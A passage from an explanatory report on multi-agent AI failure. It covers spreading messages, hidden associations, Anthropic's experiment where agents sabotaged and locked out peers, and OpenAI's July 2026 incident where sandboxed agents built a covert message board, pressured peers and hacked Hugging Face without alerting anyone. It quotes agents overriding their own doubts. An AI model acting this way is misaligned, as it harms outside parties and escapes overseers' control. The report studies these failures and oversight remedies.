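Messages could spread either more or less outside the laboratory. Most agents in the paired experiment were idle, had almost empty memories and could talk for ten turns or more, which made them easy targets. But the researchers developed their messages mainly on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the messages were less tailored to the other models. Greater capability did not reliably protect a model, since GPT-5.4 was about as likely as Haiku to adopt the messages that asked for an action. Once many agents have adopted a message, an owner may have to reset them all at once to stop them from passing it to one another again.

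The warning works because these messages are recognisable. They contain instructions to copy them, and many are full of talk about consciousness and persistence. A false report that a supplier has closed has neither feature, so we can't infer from the warning's success that ordinary errors are as easy to stop.

### Associations that nobody can see

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied influence that a reader of the messages could not recognise. Language models sometimes link things that have no obvious connection. For example, favouring the number 613 made Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to love a number linked to an animal in this way and to share its enthusiasm, then let the conversation pass from one agent to the next. They discarded the few runs in which any agent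 mentioned the animal.

The preference weakened as it passed between agents but still reached the sixth. For lions, the average linked number made the first agent 427 times as likely as usual to name the animal, and the sixth about three times as likely. Much of this increase came from talking about numbers at all, since random numbers also raised the rate. Compared with random numbers, the average linked number had about 20 times the effect on the first agent and twice the effect on the sixth. At the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was still statistically significant for only three of ten animals.

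The researchers then looked for numbers that made a model more or less truthful. In a line of three agents, the third answered 73.8% of questions correctly after a conversation about the "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after one about the "truthful" numbers. Without any conversation, the model scored 78.7%. Having an irrelevant conversation about numbers therefore lowered accuracy by more than four points, while the numbers' hidden association with deceit or truthfulness made a difference of less than half a point.

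Comparing both studies, Anderson notes that hidden associations would be much harder to filter or monitor than the messages in *Mind Viruses*. But on present evidence they are also much weaker, and an effect that fades at every step can't grow the way an epidemic does. The associations also differ from model to model, so an agent running on another model would probably repeat the number without acquiring the preference. For now, the obvious messages are the more serious concern. Hidden associations would matter more if someone found them in large current models, which these experiments did not test, and if they affected something more important than a favourite animal.

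### The slow loop through training

Agents' output can also affect future agents, because providers train later models on material that includes the posts, articles and code agents publish. A fault in that material may take months or years to reach a new model, but every agent that runs on the model may then share it. Hammond and colleagues mention that training on other models' output could make correlated failures worse.

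Behaviour, as well as facts, may spread this way. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack. Anderson expects accounts of the incident to appear in future training data. He doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated ones could reinforce the behaviour from one generation of models to the next. Filtering the training data might not remove the behaviour entirely, because earlier research that Weckbecker and colleagues build on found that a model can pick up another's bias by training on its output, even when that output looks meaningless.

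The best-known worry about this loop is model collapse, in which models progressively lose variety and quality as each learns from the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents drawn at random from its predecessor's output. The chance that the first set doesn't mention the fact is 37% (0.999 to the power 1,000). If it doesn't, no later model in the chain can learn it.

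Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real training. The example replaces all the old documents every time, whereas developers can keep their human-written text and add to it. The fact then can't disappear, although it can become harder to find. If nine more batches of 1,000 documents don't mention it, it appears in one document out of 10,000. Developers can also select what they add, for example by keeping only code that passes its tests, and training on that data can improve a model. Models have kept improving while the amount of AI-written text on the web has grown, which is good evidence against a general collapse in the near future.

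This evidence is weaker for rare facts, which hardly affect a model's average performance. Keeping the old text also does nothing about new errors that agents have spread widely. If 225 agents repeat on public web pages the false claim that a supplier has closed, a model's training data may include 225 apparently separate reports of the closure and perhaps only one page from the supplier announcing its holiday.

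## Agents with conflicting instructions

Agents can cause harm even when everything they have read is true and each instruction is reasonable, because two owners may have asked for incompatible things.

Suppose a company's sales and billing departments share a customer list. The sales agent has instructions to add country codes to the phone numbers, and the billing agent has instructions to remove the codes because the billing software rejects them. Neither agent has information about the other. Both run every 30 minutes, so each can undo the other's work 48 times a day.

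The sales agent may at first assume that its change didn't save, and make it again. After several reversals it can tell that something is changing the numbers back, but the list doesn't show whether the cause is a bug, an attacker or a colleague with different instructions. If the agent concludes that it is being obstructed, it might make the list read-only to protect its work. The billing agent then can't do its job, and has better evidence of obstruction than the sales agent had. It may remove the protection and restrict the sales agent's access. Each agent sees its own steps as defensive and the other's as hostile.

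Agents could clear up conflicting instructions by talking, but they seldom seek each other out. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. Even when the agents had a directory of the others, they often contacted nobody unless the task's wording pointed them to a colleague.

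### Three migrations of one program

In its August 2026 research, Anthropic deliberately created such a conflict. Researchers started three copies of a Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and asked each to rewrite the same Python program in a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program ran on a fourth machine, where the agents had administrator rights. No agent knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs per model and watched each run for four hours.

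Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out of the shared machine and disguised some of their own programs. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that cutting off the others could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless struggle that would leave the program unusable.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

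In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. But the 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Anthropic counts as truces some runs in which an agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and greater skill lets a model use force sooner.

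*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the research, compares the experiment to a stress test, because the researchers supplied both the contradictory tasks and the administrator rights. The results therefore show how a conflict can develop, but not how often one would arise. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details. The agents in each run were also copies of one model, which may have helped them understand one another once they talked. Agents from different providers might find it harder to agree on a truce.

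Using many agents does not necessarily lead to conflict. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* describes how Mike Krieger, who works at Anthropic, used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The agents had one owner and one target language, and their work had to pass eight checkpoints, three rounds of critical review and a final comparison with the original program.

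### Settling the matter by a contest

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest. They tested how well the program performed in each language, and the winner kept control of the program. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded to the Rust agent and gave up their assigned tasks.

This outcome is arguably a success. Only one version could replace the original, so two of the three instructions had to fail, and a performance test is a far better way to choose than sabotage. The agents also ended up with a working program.

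The commentary argues that although the truce succeeded, the delegation failed because two of the three users lost what they had asked for. This seems right. A user might want Go because the company's programmers know it, and a speed test would then be irrelevant. The test also wasn't impartial, because the Rust agent proposed it expecting Rust to win, and reminded itself not to be seen as picking favourable measures.

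The agents could have run the same tests, sent the results to their owners and waited for them to decide. Anthropic's 98% figure includes truces whether or not the agents left the decision to a person.

### Eighty agents and one game

Agents can also interfere with one another when they share a goal. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and gave each group a discussion forum and a shared store of code. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it. The number of pairs of agents whose changes might clash rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80.

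In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely because they hardly worked together. Anthropic measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from others, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18, while an agent that shared no files would score 0. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent scored low. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

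All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and incomprehensible interfaces. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, so the results don't show whether Sonnet 5's way of working leads to a better product. They do show that having few conflicts is weak evidence of good teamwork, because agents can avoid conflicts by staying out of one another's files.

### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known classification of such failures, though it covers the previous generation of models. It draws on more than 1,600 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks and identifies 14 kinds of failure. It attributes 44.2% of the failures to the design of the system, 32.3% to agents working at cross purposes and 23.5% to poor checking of the result. One of the 14 kinds is failing to ask for clarification, as the migrating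 agents did when they first found that their work had been undone.

Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a common task. Shekkizhar and colleagues extended the work to agents with separate owners and private information, and found 20 kinds of failure. In one case, a security agent marked a software package as malicious and told the team to block it. The release agent shipped it anyway, because the message could not stop the release. In another, a supplier's agent and a customer's agent agreed on a $24,000 settlement for a broken service contract. The settlement passed all ten checks on the outcome, even though the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

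Automated tools did much of the sorting of these records, and Shekkizhar and colleagues say their evidence concerns which failures occur, not how often. Knowing which failures occur is enough to show that a score for the final result can miss serious faults in how agents reached it.

### When a team ignores an objection

An owner's instruction can also conflict with the standards that a provider has trained into its model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model across twelve tasks. In ten of them, an AI consultancy advised a business on a problem that a real company had handled in a way US regulators alleged was illegal, such as raising a bank's profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, an AI software team built a news recommender and a system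 for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, "ethics" meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, it meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer sepsis cases. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

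| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often than teams did, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap between single agents and teams on these tasks with Opus 4.1. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

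Shen and colleagues found two causes in the records. Managers divided the work into narrow parts, and concerns they didn't write into each part tended to get dropped. Agents also failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, some agents emailed ethical objections to colleagues, who ignored the objections and left the objectors out of later emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation and didn't mention that the two conflicted.

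Some of the gap may exist because teams were better at the assigned task. The researchers gave false news stories higher view counts on average, so a team that was better at finding popular articles would recommend more misinformation even if it gave accuracy the same weight as a single agent did. Better task performance can't explain the ignored emails. The gap also depends heavily on the model. It nearly vanished in two settings with Opus 4.5, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with the GPT models they tried. Owners therefore can't assume that a team will behave worse than one agent, or that it will behave as well.

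### Which remedies would work

The simplest remedy is to give each file a single owner among the agents, as the newer models more or less did in the game. This prevents overwriting and sometimes removes the conflict. For example, the customer list could have two columns for phone numbers, one for each department. But some things can't be divided. People can keep three versions of a program while they compare them, but only one can replace the original.

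A lock reserves a file or service for one agent until that agent releases it. Locks stop two agents from saving over each other's work at the same moment, but they don't resolve conflicting instructions. The sales agent would lock the list, add the country codes and release it, and the billing agent would then lock it and take them out. Locks can also stop work entirely. If one agent holds the customer list while waiting for the price list, and another holds the price list while waiting for the customer list, neither can continue. Programmers usually prevent this by making every program take locks in the same order, or by letting locks expire. An expiry time is hard to choose for agents, because one round may take a minute and the next an hour.

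An arbiter can deal with incompatible goals if its decisions are binding. In the game project, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* offers the plausible explanation that the agent had no power to cancel work or control budgets. Cemri and colleagues did raise a team's success by 9.4% when they gave one agent the final say. The malicious package might not have shipped if the release software had required the security agent's approval. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that checks worked only when the system enforced them. They also found that a sealed-bid auction defeated deceptive bidders because its rules always gave the item to the highest authorised bid.

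An arbiter that runs on the same model as the other agents may share their blind spots, as Claudius's manager did. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that teams built on one model had more trouble recovering from mistakes, but teams that mixed models had more trouble communicating. Adding a reviewer isn't enough, since simple review steps didn't close the gap that Shen and colleagues measured.

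Asking a person is the best remedy when owners want incompatible things, because only the owners can change what they want. It takes time, particularly at night, but a program that waits until morning usually does less damage than agents that spend hours undoing each other's changes. The agent also has to recognise when to ask. A workable rule would be to stop and ask after the same change has been reversed three times, which would take the sales agent about an hour and a half.

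A rule to stop and ask can backfire if it applies to only one agent, because an agent that doesn't stop may then get its way. This is presumably what happened when all but one of the migrating agents withdrew and the last one carried on. To prevent this, the shared system would have to freeze the disputed part for every agent until someone with authority over it decides.

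## Agents that started working together unasked: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Anthropic's migrating agents sabotaged one another partly because none knew at first that the others existed. In July 2026, by contrast, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart discovered one another and began to cooperate on a scale nobody had planned.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Every agent had its own isolated virtual machine, with no internet access and no tool for contacting other agents. During the tests, agents left this environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had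 trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was both provider and owner, so one company had set every task and could have stopped every agent.

### From a note in May to an alarm in July

The agents shared only an internal service from which they downloaded software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note on the service asking other agents for the file, though it thought this was unlikely to work. By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes, and over time they built a message board.

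Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The technical report OpenAI published alongside its summary adds a second warning. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

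On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took the service down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and had a rebuilt version running on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the board as a side effect. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following day agents had a new board. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring flagged unusual activity in the company's internal systems, and on 20 July its staff linked this to Hugging Face. This was 69 days after the first note.

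Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board or understand its significance. Some of its staff evidently did know, so poor communication was part of the failure.

Wiping the board did not end the behaviour, which training seems to have passed on within a few weeks. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and training had sometimes rewarded this kind of contact. The agent that started the main July board had no old messages to read and didn't know about a smaller board that other agents had set up about five hours earlier, so it apparently came up with the idea afresh.

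### How many agents took part

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% joined in.

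"Established" means that an agent had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The 90% figure therefore excludes agents that saw the board and quickly left, and METR adds that some of those that joined may have done so only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board.

The group grew quickly at first. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more arrived when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. A reproduction number would describe this growth poorly, because no agent had to contact the newcomers. They found the board when they searched the shared service for a solution to their difficulties.

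### From a request for help to a division of labour

The agent that started the main board had spent hours on its task and concluded it was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same service and posted a short message asking for ideas. Others found the message and posted their own. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but agents soon used more of their messages to share what they had found. Of the messages METR could sort for the whole period, agents wrote about 37,000 to share information or ideas, 19,000 to ask for something, and fewer than 4,000 to coordinate.

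About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. This successor became the board's main organiser, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents.

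Nobody had appointed the successor. Its budget probably helped, since it could keep projects going after other agents' runs ended, and the founder's notes gave it a head start. Other coordinators became more important once the attack on Hugging Face began, and assigned agents to "lanes" of work.

The agents also developed rules for things they shared. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, and could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan. In one case, a file that a team relied on disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked the teammate.

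Some conventions took more than one attempt to catch on. An agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea because the board's main list had grown too long, and this time others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let readers check who wrote them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had set up signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

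### Pressure on members

Some of the group's experiments could easily ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer.

One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it that its task was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others, and ended with "please honor commit". The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it did. A second reluctant agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance of success, but it also gave in when others pressed it.

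Agents could resist this pressure. The agent that first proposed a certain type of experiment later set one up on its own machine, but removed it after deciding that the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit to the other agents.

METR found very few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for help. It also saw no sign of free-riding, in which agents use what others have found while working only for themselves. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the agents all betrayed one another. The models or their training may explain the difference, but the situations also differed, since an agent lost little by posting a discovery on the board.

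### Where coordination failed

The rules often failed. One agent said it would go ahead with a risky plan unless another objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its HOLD. A third complained that a peer's programs were blocking its queue every few minutes and that the peer had ignored requests to pause. No program enforced these rules, just as none had enforced Ash's announcements on Discord that it was done responding.

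The group also acted on bad guesses. The agents' machines restarted from time to time, and many agents wanted to know when the next restart would come. After two large waves of restarts, one agent assumed the next would follow after a similar interval and persuaded others to speed up their work before then, but no wave came at the predicted time.

A mistake about how the test was scored wasted more effort. Within hours, agents had found a shortcut to the correct flags, but some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring would reject flags obtained this way. They posted this conclusion on the board, and hundreds of agents spent days working from it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and stopped. According to OpenAI, none of the later work raised their scores.

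METR still thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. It also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

We can learn little from the group's decline about whether such groups fall apart on their own. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. A later set of agents then rediscovered the board and began signing their messages as the earlier ones had.

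### Agents that refused

Some agents read the board and declined to take part. OpenAI quotes one that wrote, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." METR describes another that recognised the activity as malicious and kept away. It also describes one that continued but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. Neither OpenAI nor METR says how many agents declined. By METR's figures, at most 53 of the 533 established users stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

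Agents also restrained one another. One had a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO" on doing so. Another vetoed it, replying that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent dropped the idea.

The same habit of asking the group could also lead an agent to abandon its own restraint. An agent about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first then wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued. In both cases an agent treated its peers as entitled to decide, although none of them had any authority over Hugging Face or a stranger's inbox.

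No agent alerted a person. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One recognised a serious security breach at Hugging Face and wondered whether to notify someone, then noted that there was "No user". Others treated the board as the place to report a problem.

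### The causes that OpenAI names

OpenAI's first explanation is that many agents had tasks they could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The research model also rarely gave up. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning were more likely to join the board, though this may be partly because they had more time to find it.

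The second cause is training for teamwork. OpenAI trains its models to split work among several agents and exchange information through an official tool. It believes this training generalised, so agents without the tool looked for other ways to collaborate. It reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

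Third, agents adopted goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for general use. One described this as "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". An agent trained to accept work from a coordinating agent may not distinguish well between a coordinator its owner chose and an unfamiliar agent that sends it an assignment. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

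The last cause is missing safeguards. OpenAI had turned off some protections to measure the models' full ability, and it ran these tests without its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning. In a later experiment, models using the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company has since adopted stricter rules for stopping such runs.

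These explanations fit together, but the evidence varies in strength. The figures on unsolved tasks are direct and striking. The claim about teamwork training is more of an inference, since OpenAI would have to train a similar model without that training to see whether the behaviour disappeared. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, objects that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic and includes almost none of the agents' own reasoning. The shorter summary quotes some, but METR's account is much richer. METR's examination was also limited, because OpenAI set the period it covered, which left out the May training runs and everything after 13 July.

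### Whether the group made its members worse

Anderson offers two readings of the incident. The group may have led its members to do things they would not have done alone. Or it may have gathered agents that were already looking for ways to cheat, since an agent working normally on a solvable task had little reason to find the board.

There is good evidence that the inclination existed beforehand. On 8 May, before the first request for help appeared, an agent with a blocked task tried on its own to get around the limits on internet access. METR's analysis of why agents joined the attack also suggests that their own tasks were a motive. It covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and allows for several reasons per agent.

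| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access that the group could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model assigned these labels, and METR did not have time to check them closely. If they are roughly right, only a minority joined because others had asked them to or needed help.

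Other evidence suggests that the group mattered a great deal. After one agent confirmed that a way in worked, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. They may all have had their own reasons to join, but they got the plan from the board. Some also used the other agents' participation to dismiss their own doubts. One noted that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

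The two readings are compatible. Selection explains well why these particular agents were on the board, and influence explains why so many turned to the same target on the same morning. Even if the board didn't change any agent's inclinations, it increased the harm the agents could do, because whatever one agent discovered became available to hundreds.

The agents' similarity may also have mattered. Nearly all of them ran on one model and faced much the same problem, so they could have reached the same decision independently, as most of Anthropic's game-building agents did when they chose the same name. Similarity may also explain why, as METR noticed, agents often understood one another's very terse messages immediately. Testing whether the agents influenced one another or were just similar would require giving the research model the same impossible tasks with and without a board. METR could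 not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident.

### A similar case in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller case in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these.

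This is far less cooperation than at OpenAI, but it shows that the behaviour is not limited to one company's models. It also suggests that agents don't behave this way only when a task seems impossible. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe there was no permitted solution, but other agents took unauthorised actions even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters, and it warns that a few events in such conditions don't show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

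### Whether such groups tend towards larger aims

Anderson argues that groups like this will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to start or join a group. Within a group, an agent that picks up a more ambitious goal will want more influence, so it will try harder to spread that goal. Finally, when people or accidents break up groups, the ones with the most persistent goals are most likely to survive or form again.

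He acknowledges that the OpenAI incident gives mixed support. The agents did look for help after getting stuck, as the first reason predicts. But they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and even a modest task can be impossible. Anderson expects this to change as models improve, because eventually only the most ambitious goals will be too hard for one agent. That would follow if all tasks were possible, but people will presumably go on setting faulty ones that even more capable agents can't complete.

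On the second reason, the group's methods became more ambitious while its purpose hardly changed. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, and some later gained control of parts of OpenAI's systems, but throughout the period METR studied they were still trying to pass a test. The board's main organiser seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to its task. It is also unclear whether ambitious goals spread better than modest ones. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones.

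OpenAI wiped one message board, and agents running on a model with the same training made another. This could be an example of the third reason, but the wipe did not select among competing groups with different goals. The incident better supports Anderson's point about reinforcement through training data, though that reinforcement would make such groups more common without necessarily making their aims larger.

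Even if these objections are right, the group was still dangerous. The agents were only trying to pass a test when they broke into another company's servers, so a group can do serious damage without any larger goal.

### The word "rogue"

Many reports said the agents had gone "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides important issues. The word suggests that the agents turned against their owner for their own purposes, when most were trying to succeed at a task OpenAI had given them. It also draws attention away from the people who set impossible tasks and let the tests continue after a warning.

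Describing the agents as simply doing their task can mislead too, because METR found that agents often stated in their reasoning that they were acting outside it, and went on anyway. Fortune (2026) had written in July, before the detailed reports came out, that the AI "was just completing a task" and might not have regarded its work as cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may be true of its intentions.

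The agents' descriptions of themselves should also be read with caution. The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and described some of their actions as altruistic. Language models learn such words from human writing, and using them doesn't show that the agents had loyalties like those of people. METR also warns that the AI models it used to read the transcripts may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

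## Noticing a problem and stopping the agents

OpenAI's agents left their first note 69 days before its staff connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Once agents have begun to do damage, the total depends largely on how long they continue:

harm before a stop ≈ rate of harm × (time to notice + time to act).

Suppose a fault makes a company's agents send 200 wrong payments an hour. If the staff take six hours to notice the fault and another half-hour to stop the agents, 1,300 wrong payments go out. Halving the time to stop the agents would prevent 50 of those payments, while halving the time to notice the fault would prevent 600.

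This rule holds only if the rate of wrong payments is steady. A slow response does far more damage if the fault spreads from agent to agent and the rate grows. If the rate doubles every hour, the same six and a half hours produce about 26,000 wrong payments, about 7,700 of them in the last half-hour.

### How much people can check

A company with 1,000 agents, each taking 40 actions an hour around the clock, has 960,000 actions a day to supervise. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 840 in seven hours, so checking everything would take 1,143 reviewers a day. If each reviewer had two days off a week, the company would have to employ 1,600 of them to supervise its 1,000 agents.

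Checking a random 1% of actions takes only about a dozen people a day, but it often misses short episodes. If an agent goes wrong for five actions, the sample has a 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, chance of including at least one of them. For fifty actions, the chance is about 40%. The reviewer also has to recognise the harmful action, which may look like any other payment or email. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful actions they see, the chances fall to about 2.5% and 22%.

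Sampling is much better at catching faults that many agents share. If 1% of all actions are wrong, a day's sample will contain about 96 wrong ones, and somebody will probably notice. These shared faults can do the most damage at once, but they are also the easiest to find by sampling.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and having people review the irreversible, external or unfamiliar ones. In Anthropic's data on nearly a million tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. The same share here would be 7,680 actions a day, which ten reviewers could handle. But the software has to identify the risky actions correctly, and it would not flag the 960 harmless-looking replies from an agent that keeps answering the same 20 emails.

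### Why approval weakens with repetition

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A reviewer who handles 840 requests a day will see a harmful one about every 12 working days. The reviewer could approve everything unread and still be right 99.99% of the time, and so gets almost no feedback that rewards careful reading.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Automation does the routine work and leaves people to monitor it, but even motivated people can't watch closely for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. They must also take over when the machine fails, with little recent practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reviewing later experiments, found that both experts and beginners trust automated aids too much, and that training and instructions don't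 prevent this.

Most of that research concerned pilots and operators whose machines did a narrow range of things. AI agents do more varied work, which may hold a reviewer's attention better but also makes mistakes harder to recognise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* predicts the same problems with agents, including reviewers who approve by reflex and gradually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

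The same guidance suggests planting known mistakes among the requests. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the company can estimate that they miss roughly 40% of similar real mistakes, but the test doesn't cover kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. The company can also set a maximum load for each reviewer and slow the agents down when the queue exceeds it. Slowing the agents makes them less useful, which is presumably why companies would rather let the queue grow.

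### Using AI to watch AI

An AI monitor can read all 960,000 actions, including those taken overnight. OpenAI estimates that its current system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

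Even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose ten of the day's actions are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless actions. It raises 969 alarms, of which 960 are false. Because less than 1% of the alarms are real, the people who check them face the same repetition that weakened approval.

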